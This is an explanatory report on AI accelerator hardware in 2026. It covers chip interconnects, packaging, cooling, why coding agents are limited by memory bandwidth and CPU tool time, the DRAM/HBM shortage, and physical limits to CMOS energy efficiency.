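Google links up to 9,600 of its TPU 8t training chips in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces connect to each other. This works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but messages to distant chips pass through many others. In an 8 × 8 × 16 grid, which has 1,024 chips, a message travels at most half the length of each dimension, so the longest route has 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026) explain in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* that Google chose a different layout for the TPU 8i, its chip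 for running models. Each group contains eight fully connected boards of four chips, and direct optical links join the groups. The longest route among 1,024 chips is then seven steps.

Dense racks are demanding to build and run. The Helios rack draws 225 to 245 kilowatts and needs about 385 litres of coolant a minute. If the coolant is mostly water and absorbs all the heat, it warms by about 9 °C. Plugging in one switch tray, which has 1,728 connections, takes a force equal to the weight of about 310 kilograms, so the trays have long levers.

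### Optical links

Copper loses more of a signal as the data rate and distance increase, so longer connections use light in glass fibres. In most data centres, the electrical signal first crosses a circuit board to a plug-in module that converts it to light. Nvidia puts the signal loss in such a system at about 22 decibels, so less than 1% of the power arrives. Additional chips then have to restore the signal, which uses more energy.

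Co-packaged optics moves the converter into the same package as the switch chip. Nvidia says this reduces the loss to about 4 decibels, so 40% of the power arrives, and makes the network about five times as energy-efficient. TSMC claims its own version only doubles energy efficiency but also cuts delay to a tenth. The companies may be measuring different parts of the network, since Nvidia's design also removes the chips that restore the signal.

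The disadvantage of co-packaged optics is that technicians can replace a failed plug-in module in minutes, but can't do the same for a converter inside a package. Nvidia keeps the lasers outside the package, which makes them easier to replace. So far, Nvidia uses co-packaged optics in the network between racks. According to SemiAnalysis (2026), its future NVL576 and NVL1152 systems will also use co-packaged optics to join several racks into one machine.

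### The accelerators of late 2026

The table lists peak speeds in petaFLOP/s, or thousands of trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. A dash marks a missing figure.

| | Nvidia Rubin | AMD MI455X | Google TPU 8t | Google TPU 8i | Amazon Trainium3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 3 nm | N2 and N3 | – | – | 3 nm (reported) |
| Compute dies | 2 | 8 | – | – | 2 |
| Transistors | 336 billion | 320 billion | – | – | – |
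| 4-bit speed | 35 | 40.3 | 12.6 | 10.1 | 2.52 |
| 8-bit speed | 17.5 | 20.1 | – | – | 2.52 |
| 16-bit speed | 4 | 5 | – | – | 0.67 |
| HBM capacity | 288 GB | 432 GB | 216 GB | 288 GB | 144 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s | 8.6 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s |
| Power | 1.8–2.3 kW (reported) | Over 2 kW (estimated) | – | – | – |

The figures for the MI455X come mainly from AMD, and those for Trainium3 from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) and technical documentation. AMD doesn't publish how much power the MI455X uses, but ServeTheHome infers from the consumption of a whole rack that the chip uses more than two kilowatts.

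AMD's MI455X leads Nvidia's Rubin by 15% in 4-bit arithmetic only when sparsity is excluded. With sparsity, Nvidia rates Rubin at 50 petaFLOP/s, 24% above the MI455X. Earlier Nvidia chips reached their sparse ratings only if developers pruned and retrained their models. Rubin can instead discard small values while a model runs, and Nvidia says most models need no changes, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). If that holds in general use, more customers will get some of the extra speed.

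Google's individual chips are much slower, partly by choice. The TPU 8t uses HBM3E and has 11.5% less memory bandwidth than its predecessor. Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* describes this as a way to lower costs and improve yields.

### What the makers have announced for 2027 and 2028

Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. Nvidia originally planned to give it four reticle-sized dies, 100 petaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic and one terabyte of HBM4E, as Wccftech's *NVIDIA Shows Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip For The First Time* reports. According to unofficial reports in HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026), Nvidia has since cancelled the four-die package because of technical problems, and it may have to use more packages to get the same performance. Its new Kyber rack holds up to 144 GPUs on vertical boards, a layout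 that heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) links to rising power consumption.

Nvidia has said that Feynman will use stacked dies and custom HBM, but has given few numbers. Wccftech lists Feynman's process as A16, with a question mark. AMD expects to release the MI430X in 2027. It is a version of AMD's current generation for scientific computing, with 432 gigabytes of HBM4.

Amazon is developing Trainium4, which should have at least six times Trainium3's 4-bit performance, three times its 8-bit performance and four times its memory bandwidth, according to Converge Digest. That would be about 7.6 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 19.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. Trainium4 would match Rubin's bandwidth but have less than half its 8-bit speed.

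### From Blackwell to Rubin

Without sparsity, Nvidia's Rubin is 3.5 times as fast as Blackwell in 4-bit arithmetic. valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2* attributes this gain to three changes. The number of processing blocks rose from 160 to 224, each block does twice as many 4-bit operations per cycle, and the clock frequency rose from 1.90 to 2.38 gigahertz. These factors multiply to the full gain (1.4 × 2 × 1.25 = 3.5). Nvidia advertises a fivefold gain, but that figure compares Rubin's rating with sparsity (50 petaFLOP/s) to Blackwell's rating without it (10).

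Combining them with the transistor count, which rose from 208 billion to 336 billion, gives another breakdown, again with shares on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More transistors | 1.62 | 38% |
| Higher clock frequency | 1.25 | 18% |
| More 4-bit operations per transistor in each cycle | 1.73 | 44% |
| Shorter number format | 1 | 0% |
| Product | 3.5 | 100% |

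Most of the extra transistors come from the denser process. Both chips have two compute dies close to the reticle limit, but Nvidia moved from TSMC's N5 family to N3, which multiplies density by about 1.3 for a typical chip and 1.6 for pure logic. Rubin's gain should fall in between, because Nvidia moved some of the circuits for external connections to separate small dies and used the space for logic. Additional silicon therefore contributed a factor of at most 1.24 (1.62 ÷ 1.3).

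The number format hasn't changed, but almost half of Rubin's gain depends on short numbers. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast as the B300, a later version of Blackwell, which is about the same as the increase in transistors. Nvidia doubled the work per block only for 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, and let 64-bit speed in ordinary circuits fall from 40 to 33 trillion operations per second.

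The MI455X, from AMD's latest generation, has 256 processing blocks, the same number as the MI355X, but its 4-bit speed is four times as high. StorageReview attributes all of that gain to each block doing more per cycle. The number of transistors rose by 73%, and 16-bit speed only doubled.

The table has no separate row for higher power because it results from the extra transistors and faster clock. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* puts Rubin at about 1.8 kilowatts, 0.4 kilowatts more than the B300. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, a weaker source, also lists a 2.3-kilowatt mode. Rubin has 2.3 times the B300's 4-bit speed. If it can reach that peak at 1.8 kilowatts, its performance per watt is 1.8 times the B300's, and higher power would account for 30% of the gain in speed. If the peak requires 2.3 kilowatts, performance per watt is 1.4 times the B300's, and higher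 power would account for 59%.

### Heat, package size and packaging capacity

Most of the heat from Nvidia's Rubin GPU comes from about 1,600 square millimetres of silicon. A two-kilowatt kitchen hotplate spreads its heat over roughly 20 times that area. Air can't carry the heat away fast enough, so Nvidia and AMD cool chips like this with liquid.

Nvidia's racks accept coolant as warm as 45 °C. In most climates, outside air can cool water that warm without refrigeration, which leaves more electricity for the chips. However, warmer coolant makes it harder to keep the chips cool, and ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) cites a rule that chips wear out about twice as fast for every 10 to 15 °C increase.

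Larger packages make cooling harder. TSMC's 14-reticle package, due in 2028, will have room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. If each die drew as much power as Rubin's, the package would draw 9 to 12 kilowatts. It would have two HBM stacks per compute die, compared with Rubin's four, so each stack would have to be twice as fast to give each die the same bandwidth.

Putting more dies in a package saves some energy by shortening connections, but otherwise does little for efficiency. If a data centre can't get more electricity, its owner can add chips only by running all of them more slowly at a lower voltage. Nvidia now sells this as a feature, and says careful power management can fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget with little effect on performance. Its plan for a 100-megawatt data centre has 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including processors,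 networks and cooling. Larger improvements will have to come from using less energy per operation, which is the main benefit of A16 and A14.

Wafer size limits package size. The largest square that fits on a 300-millimetre wafer is 45,000 square millimetres, or 52 reticles. TSMC plans a 40-reticle system for 2029 that would cover about 34,000 square millimetres. Large packages can also warp, because their materials expand by different amounts as they heat up.

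Packaging capacity is a more immediate constraint. TSMC expects its CoWoS and SoIC capacity to grow by more than 80% a year through 2027, according to Focus Taiwan, but a 14-reticle package takes up 2.5 times as much area as a 5.5-reticle one. If capacity grew 80% a year for two years and every package went from 5.5 to 14 reticles, TSMC could make 3.2 times as much packaging area but only 27% more packages. Intel's competing method, EMIB-T, embeds small silicon bridges in the package's base instead of using a full interposer.

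## What do AI agents need from hardware?

AI agents need larger and faster memory more than they need faster arithmetic. An agent keeps a long record of its work, and the accelerator has to read a stored form of the whole record to generate each word fragment. Agents also need ordinary processors (CPUs) to run their tools. Memory and CPUs were both scarce in 2026. Much of the progress in accelerators comes from short number formats, but these help little with most CPU work, so CPU progress depends more on better transistors.

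### One step of a coding agent

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. The agent works in a loop. At the start of each step, a program on a CPU assembles the model's input from instructions, the developer's request and a record of what the agent has done so far. An accelerator then processes the new part of this input in a phase called prefill, when it can handle all the new tokens in parallel.

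In the next phase, decode, the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The output is often a short command, known as a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run the tests. A CPU carries out the command, and the program adds the result to the record for the next step. The loop ends when the model writes an answer to the developer instead of another command.

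In each layer of a language model, a mechanism called attention compares the newest token with every earlier one. It uses two lists of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The keys determine how much weight each token gets, and the model adds up the values using those weights. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the accelerator computes them once and stores them in memory, in what is called the KV cache.

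The cache can be large even for a small model. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, has 32 layers. Each layer has 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, a token takes up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes. A record of 68,000 tokens therefore needs 8.9 gigabytes (GB) of cache, more than half the 16 GB that the model's weights take up.

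The accelerator can also keep the cache from one step to the next, which is called prefix caching. If the new input begins with exactly the same text as the last one, only the added tokens need prefill. This saves most of the prefill work, but decode still has to read the whole cache for every token.

### Why memory limits decode

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. When a chip decodes a single stream (one agent or conversation), it uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, which is 2 operations per byte with 8-bit weights. Nvidia's Rubin can perform about 900 8-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so a single stream would use about 0.2% of its arithmetic capacity. During prefill, the chip uses each weight it reads for all the new tokens. With 500 new tokens, the intensity is about 1,000 operations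 per byte, enough to keep Rubin's arithmetic circuits busy.

Decode can't run faster than the memory can supply data:

tokens per second per stream ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Suppose a model has 20 GB of active weights (the weights it uses for each token), and the agent's cache holds 68,000 tokens at 100 kilobytes each, or 6.8 GB. The chip then has to read 26.8 GB per token. If it reads 8 terabytes per second (TB/s), like Nvidia's B300, a single stream can't exceed about 300 tokens per second.

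Operators generate more tokens per second on each chip by decoding several streams together. The chip then reads the weights once per round for all the streams, but each stream has its own cache.

| Streams | Data read per round | Tokens per second per stream | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.8 GB | 299 | 299 |
| 8 | 74.4 GB | 108 | 860 |
| 32 | 237.6 GB | 34 | 1,077 |

With 32 streams, the caches account for 92% of the data. Adding more streams could not raise the total above 1,176 tokens per second, the rate the chip would reach if it read only the caches. Without caches to read, the chip could run each of the 32 streams at up to 400 tokens per second, for a total of 12,800. Reading the long records therefore cuts the chip's potential output by more than nine-tenths.

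Real systems are slower than these limits. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. Streams that need different experts share fewer weights, so the chip has to read more than 20 GB of weights per round. Memory capacity is also a constraint, because the active weights and 32 caches would already fill most of the B300's 288 GB.

*Where Should Agents Live?* (Fortuna, Hanžel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to energy by multiplying the time a chip spends reading by its power. The paper's model of prefill and decode matched measurements on two Nvidia chips with an average error of about 10%. In its illustration, a B300 drawing 1.4 kilowatts uses 4.7 joules per token with one stream and 1.3 joules with 32. Sharing the weights therefore cuts the energy per token by a factor of 3.6. Adding more streams could save little more,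 because reading the cache alone takes 1.2 joules per token.

### How coding agents behave in practice

*Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of one week's use of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding agent, in June 2026. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) collected a smaller but more detailed set of records from 43 developers who used two other coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

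| | GitHub Copilot | Claude Code and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 13.5 million | 4,265 |
| Model calls | 761 million | 357,000 |
| Median input already in cache | 63,000 tokens | 119,000 tokens |
| Median output | 247 tokens, without reasoning | 214 tokens, with reasoning |
| Share of input found in cache | About 90% on average | 95.7% overall |
| Median tool call | 0.17 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

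The median Copilot call had 68,000 input tokens in total, compared with about 750 for text requests in earlier studies of chatbots. Later work has used a cache hit rate of 93%, which is the 63,000 cached tokens divided by 68,000. Liu and colleagues also measured the rate for each call and found a median of about 98% and an average of about 90%. The average is lower because about one call in ten had few or no cached tokens.

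Long pauses often cause these misses. Copilot's hit rate stayed high when developers took less than two minutes to reply, but fell to almost nothing after ten minutes, probably because the system had cleared the cache to make room. Switching to another model also makes the old cache useless. A third cause is compaction, in which the agent summarises its record as it approaches the model's length limit. Only 7.8% of sessions included a compaction, but those sessions used 44% of all tokens. Even rare misses add up, and Zhu and colleagues found that misses caused 3.8 times as much prefill as new input did.

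Agents also need fast decoding for each stream, not just high total output. The agent itself started 87% of Copilot's model calls, usually after reading a tool's result, so most calls had to wait for the previous one to finish. An average session had 41 calls. Some calls overlapped, but typically only slightly.

In the Codex data, decoding also slows as records grow. The median speed fell from about 74 tokens per second with 12,000 input tokens to about 55 with 185,000. In the illustration, if all 32 records grew that much, each stream would become about ten times slower. The real decline may be smaller because streams decoded together share the delay caused by one long record. OpenAI may also use smaller caches or spread them over more chips.

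### Energy per request

*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) uses the Copilot figures to estimate the energy an agent's model call needs. It fits a four-coefficient formula to measurements of 13 models on Nvidia's H100, with an average error of 12%, and applies the formula to Llama 3.1 8B with an output of 247 tokens.

| Energy in joules | 5,000 input tokens | 68,000, none cached | 68,000, of which 63,000 cached |
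|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 89 | 1,208 | 89 |
| Reading the KV cache | 43 | 574 | 574 |
| Rest of decode | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 138 | 1,788 | 669 |

Prefix caching removes 93% of the prefill energy, but the agent's call still needs 4.8 times as much energy as the short call. Reading the KV cache accounts for 86% of the remaining energy.

A rough calculation supports the figure for the cache. Reading 8.9 GB for each of 247 tokens adds up to about 2,200 GB. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second and draws up to 700 watts, so reading it all would take about 0.66 seconds and use up to 460 joules.

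The 6 joules for the rest of decode, however, seems too low. This part includes reading 16 GB of weights for every token, which by the same calculation would take about 830 joules for a single stream. More than 100 streams would have to share the weights to bring that down to 6 joules, but an H100's 80 GB of memory has room for only seven caches of this size. With seven streams, each call's share would be about 120 joules. The formula has no term for the number of streams, as Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues acknowledge.

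The formula also makes prefill energy proportional to the number of new tokens, although attention compares each of them with the whole record. According to Fortuna and colleagues, this work becomes significant once a record is longer than about eight times the model's width, or 33,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B. Including it would roughly triple the prefill energy at 68,000 tokens. With both corrections, the cached call would need nearly 1,000 joules, and reading the cache would account for about 60% of that instead of 86%. The true share is probably higher than 60%, because most steps add far fewer than 5,000 tokens and the Copilot output figure leaves out reasoning tokens.

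*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) compared single queries, single agents and groups of agents on five software tasks, using six open models. On average, the groups used 6.4 times as much energy as a single query and took 6.1 times as long. They had the highest average accuracy only at finding security flaws, and the single query did best on the other four tasks.

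Fortuna and colleagues found a similar pattern when agents had to repair faults in a simulated telecoms system. Groups of agents used up to 23.9 times as much energy as a single agent when running one model, and up to 4 times as much when running a newer one, but they did not succeed consistently more often. Sending text between agents took less than 0.25% of the energy. Nearly all the extra energy was used by the receiving agents to process that text again. Both studies used fairly small open models, so larger models might benefit more from working in groups.

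### Why bandwidth matters more than arithmetic

We can use the data from Zhu and colleagues to estimate how much an agent would gain from each kind of improvement. The average step in their data prefilled about 6,550 tokens and decoded 523. The average prefill is much larger than the median of 875 because a few steps had to rebuild the whole cache.

Suppose the chip in the illustration performs 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and serves 32 streams. At peak speed, prefill for one such step would take about 0.05 seconds of the chip's time, or 0.16 seconds if attention triples the work. Decode would take 0.49 seconds. With the longer prefill, doubling the arithmetic speed would save about 12% of the total time, while doubling the memory bandwidth would save about 38%.

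Arithmetic speed has grown much faster than memory bandwidth. On Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, the number of operations per byte needed to keep a chip busy therefore rises by about a third every year, while decoding from a KV cache stays at a few operations per byte. Adding streams doesn't raise that figure, because each stream has its own cache. Agents limited by this kind of decoding would lose much less if arithmetic speed stopped improving than if bandwidth did.

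Keeping an agent's cache in SRAM, the faster memory on the processor itself, would avoid HBM's limited bandwidth, but SRAM takes up too much space. At the density of TSMC's N2, a single agent's 6.8 GB cache would need about 1,430 square millimetres of silicon, nearly the area of Rubin's two large dies. SRAM has become denser much more slowly than logic, so designers have had to keep the caches in HBM.

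### Separate chips for prefill and decode

Operators can run prefill and decode on different machines, since prefill needs arithmetic while decode needs memory bandwidth. One group of chips does the prefill and sends the KV cache to a second group for decoding. Moving the cache takes little time on a fast network. A 6.8 GB cache would take about 11 milliseconds at 0.6 TB/s, the speed of the links between AMD's Helios racks.

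Zhu and colleagues found signs that Anthropic and OpenAI work this way. With Claude and GPT-5.5, the system usually counted the model's last output as new input in the next step, although it had already computed the keys and values for those tokens. The researchers suggest that the decoding machines discard the keys and values instead of sending them back to shared storage. This makes the system simpler but requires some redundant prefill, which adds little computation when outputs are only a few hundred tokens long.

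Chipmakers have begun to design chips for each phase. In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a chip for prefill with 128 GB of GDDR7 memory, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. Google's TPU 8i, its chip for running models, has 65% more memory bandwidth per 4-bit operation than the TPU 8t, its training chip.

Other companies keep the model in SRAM. Cerebras makes a processor from an entire wafer and says it has 44 GB of SRAM with 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth, more than 1,000 times that of Rubin's HBM. This could hold the illustration's weights and three agents' caches. The Groq accelerator that Samsung manufactures has about 500 MB of SRAM, so the weights alone would fill 40 chips and each agent's cache another 14. These designs can give a few users very fast responses, but they need a lot of silicon for each agent with a long record.

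A compromise is to keep the weights in SRAM and the caches in HBM on other chips. In the illustration, a single stream could then run at up to 1,176 tokens per second instead of 299. With 32 streams, the limit per stream would rise only from 34 to 37, because most of the data being read is already from the caches. Keeping the weights in SRAM therefore helps most when an operator serves few agents at a time.

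### Making the cache smaller

Model developers can reduce the amount of data read during decode. In the original form of attention, each layer has many attention heads, which make separate comparisons using their own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets, so its cache for 68,000 tokens takes up 8.9 GB instead of 36 GB. Multi-head latent attention, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one shorter list and reconstructs them when needed. This takes extra arithmetic but saves bandwidth, which is usually worthwhile during decode.

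Storing the cache in fewer bits also helps. In the illustration with 32 streams, halving the size of the caches would raise the limit from 34 to 62 tokens per second per stream, while halving the size of the weights would raise it only to 35. Smaller number formats can therefore still speed up agents after they stop speeding up arithmetic, but developers have to make sure that rounding errors in the cache don't make the model worse at using its record.

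Another approach is sparse attention, in which the model reads only the parts of the record that seem relevant. Zhu and colleagues recommend it because agents' records are so long, but the model may skip something it needs.

Agents can also shorten the record through compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary. In the Copilot data, the median compaction removed 73% of the input tokens, which reduces the work of later decoding. But the accelerator has to rebuild most of the cache, because the old cache depended on the replaced text. Writing the summary also takes a median of about 22% of the time the agent spends on the developer's request.

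### The memory shortage of 2026

Memory makers produce HBM and ordinary DRAM from the same limited supply of wafers. By late 2025, they were using more of those wafers for HBM and server memory, which left fewer for phones and personal computers. The Korea Herald's *Memory supercycle builds as HBM demand lifts Samsung, SK hynix earnings* reports that contract prices for DRAM rose from $3.75 in January 2025 to $19.50 in November.

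In January 2026, the research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary DRAM to rise by 55 to 60% in the first quarter (Evertiq, *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026*, 2026). About a month later, it raised the forecast to 90 to 95% (Evertiq, *DRAMpocalypse*, 2026).

Worldwide DRAM revenue was almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369% higher than a year earlier. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* attributes nearly all of this increase to higher prices, since the amount of memory shipped rose only about 4%. A standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026.

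Ordinary DRAM now costs about $2 per gigabit, and the research firm Counterpoint expects HBM4 to approach $4. At $4, the 288 GB of memory in a Rubin would cost about $9,200, compared with an estimated $2,900 for all the memory in a B200. A 6.8 GB cache would occupy about $220 worth of HBM for as long as the agent was using it. This gives operators a reason to clear the caches of idle agents, even though rebuilding a cache takes energy and time. They can also move idle caches to ordinary DRAM, but that has become expensive too.

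The shortage will probably last. Samsung said in October 2026 that it would get worse in 2027 and continue into 2028, and that customers had already reserved all the HBM4 it would make in 2027. One reason is that the next generations of HBM will use larger dies, so each wafer will yield fewer. SK Hynix, another large memory maker, expects the shortage to last until as late as 2030. Both companies profit from high prices and early long-term contracts, but the price increases show that demand does exceed supply.

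The price data don't separate agents from other uses of AI. However, a typical Copilot call needs about 90 times as much cache as a chatbot request with 750 input tokens, so a shift from chatbots to agents raises the demand for memory even if the number of users stays the same.

### How much time agents spend on tools

Two studies of coding agents seem to conflict on how much CPUs matter. Liu and colleagues report that Copilot spent 85.4% of its time on model calls and 4.7% on tools, while Zhu and colleagues found that tools took 59.8% of the response time of Claude Code and Codex.

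Much of the difference probably comes from comparing typical cases with totals. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, the median request involved 29 seconds of model time and only 0.3 seconds of tool time. But a few commands, such as large builds and experiments, run for many minutes, and the 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute took 85% of the tool time. Copilot's tool calls are also uneven, with a median of 0.17 seconds and an average of 16.7 seconds. At an average of 7.6 tool calls and 396 seconds per request, tools would account for about a third of Copilot's total time too. The time for a typical request therefore depends mainly on the accelerator, while the total running time also depends heavily on tools.

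In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), Raj, Kundu and colleagues measured five kinds of agents on two machines, one with an RTX Pro 6000, a workstation GPU, and the other with a faster H200. Two of the five researchers work for Intel, which sells CPUs.

| Agent | CPU or tool share of time, RTX Pro 6000 | CPU or tool share of time, H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
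| Question answering with document search | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Chemistry agent, large molecules | 85% | 88% |

The CPU's share of the coding agent's running time went up mostly because the faster GPU finished its part sooner. The machines also had different CPUs, so the GPU may not explain the whole change. Raj and colleagues used models with at most 32 billion weights, and a larger model would spend more time on the GPU and reduce the CPU's share.

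They also found that CPUs slow down more than GPUs when many agents run at once. When the number of simultaneous coding tasks rose from 64 to 128, the average model call took 6 to 18% longer, but the average tool call took 53 to 94% longer. The CPUs had only 64 and 72 cores, so the tasks had to share them. CPUs also accounted for up to a third of the coding agent's energy use above idle, and for 61% with document search.

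### More CPUs per GPU

Server makers have increased the number of CPUs per accelerator. Nvidia's DGX H100 server, introduced in 2022, has two CPUs for eight GPUs, or 14 CPU cores per GPU. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 36 CPUs for 72 GPUs, or 44 cores per GPU. Agents can't be the only reason, because Nvidia's Blackwell racks, announced in 2024 before coding agents were widespread, already had one CPU for every two GPUs.

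The right ratio of CPU cores to GPUs depends on the work. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, agents spent about 1.5 times as long on tools as on model calls. If a GPU decodes 32 streams at once, about 47 other agents would be waiting for tools. If each tool kept one core busy, they would need 47 cores, close to what the Vera Rubin rack provides per GPU. But many tools spend most of their time waiting for a network or another machine, and some run on the developer's own computer.

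CPUs also became scarce in 2026. In January, Intel told investors that it couldn't make enough server processors to meet demand. In February, Reuters reported that Intel and AMD had warned customers in China about long delivery times, up to six months for some Intel server processors. Chipmakers often cite agents as a reason for the demand, but they have an interest in presenting that demand as lasting.

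Designers have fewer ways to speed up a CPU than to speed up an accelerator. Compilers, tests and web browsers need exact results and constantly choose between instructions, so engineers can't replace their numbers with 4-bit approximations or group the work into large matrix multiplications. Document search is an exception, because much of it is comparing lists of numbers, which an accelerator can do. For most other tools, designers have to make CPUs faster through higher clock speeds, more cores, larger on-chip memories or better circuit design, and the first three depend heavily on better transistors.

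Raising a CPU's clock speed speeds up its work for agents, but by a smaller factor. In *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency*, Adiletta, Ji and colleagues (2026) raised the clock speed of an Intel processor from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz. The CPU's part of the work became 1.15 times as fast with one agent and 1.34 times as fast with eight. If one part of the running time shrinks in proportion to clock speed and the rest stays the same, the part that shrinks was about a quarter of the original time with one agent and almost half with eight. The rest probably went mostly to waiting for memory, storage or other programs.

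TSMC's newest processes offer 10 to 15% more speed about every three years, far less than the gain Adiletta and colleagues tested. More cores let a server run more agents at once, but they don't shorten a tool call that runs on a single core. In the data from Zhu and colleagues, even an infinitely fast accelerator would cut the agents' total response time by a factor of only about 1.7 if the tools got no faster.

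## How close is CMOS to its physical limits?

The most efficient CMOS chip that physics allows would probably perform between 10 and 1,000 times as many operations per joule as Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2022. The low end applies if wires and supply voltages improve only as much as the chip industry expects, and the high end applies if engineers do far better. Thermodynamics sets a much lower minimum energy for a single bit, but a working chip has to use most of its energy for other things.

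### The least energy a bit can cost

Landauer's principle, which Rolf Landauer published in 1961, holds that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, kT is 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules and the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasure reduces the bit's possible values from two to one, which lowers its entropy. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must absorb heat to compensate. Ordinary logic gates constantly erase information. If an AND gate outputs 0, three different pairs of inputs could have produced it, and the output doesn't show which one did.

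Reliable switching takes far more energy than kT ln 2. If an energy barrier E holds a bit in place, the chance that thermal motion carries the bit across is roughly e^(−E/kT) per switching event. With a barrier of kT ln 2, that chance is one half. An H100 has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 gigahertz, so if a tenth of them switch in each cycle, it has about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching events per second. With a barrier of 40 kT, the chip would make about 60 errors a second. At 60 kT it would make one every three months, but a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every 80 seconds.

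*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the practical minimum energy for a switching event at about 100 kT, or 0.4 attojoules (4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules). In its simulations, one of today's best gate-all-around transistors uses 30 to 50 attojoules, which is 70 to 120 times that minimum. An arithmetic operation uses more energy still, because many transistors have to switch and each also has to charge a wire.

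### A formula for the best possible chip

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the minimum energy of a 4-bit operation by adding the cost of the transistors to the cost of the wires:

energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × W × V²

Q is the energy per switch and N is the number of switches. C is the capacitance per metre of wire, L is the average wire length, W is the number of wires charged and V is the supply voltage. For each quantity, the researchers estimated a range of values that future chips might reach.

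| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (Q) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | Earlier estimates of the minimum, 7 to 240 kT |
| Switches per operation (N) | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier, with and without overhead |
| Wire capacitance (C) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre | From a tenth of today's value to today's value |
| Wire length (L) | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | Five times the distance between gates |
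| Wires charged (W) | 30 to 3,000 | At least one per switch |
| Supply voltage (V) | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | Low-voltage circuits and the industry roadmap |

The range for the number of switches is based on a simple circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs 368 transistors, which the researchers rounded down to 300 because designers can usually simplify a complete circuit. The lower figure of 30 assumes that a tenth of them switch during each multiplication. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits multiply the total by ten.

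Judging by the H100, a tenfold overhead seems realistic. The chip has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 or so that a bare 16-bit multiplier needs.

Ho and colleagues estimated wire length by calculating how long the H100's wires would have to be to account for its 700 watts. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the answer is about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the 48-nanometre spacing between gates on a 3-nanometre process. The paper gives the transistor count as 8 × 10¹¹, but the result depends on the correct figure, 8 × 10¹⁰. They then assumed that wires would stay five times as long as the gate spacing, and that the spacing could fall to between 38 and 2.5 nanometres. The lower value is very optimistic.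 Imec, a Belgian chip research centre, expects the spacing to stop shrinking in 2030, according to Tom's Hardware.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the efficiency each time. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction. To compare this with the H100, they assumed that energy rises with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation needs 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². They concluded that improvement has a 50% chance of stopping before that point, and they summarised the remaining room for improvement as 50- to 1,000-fold.

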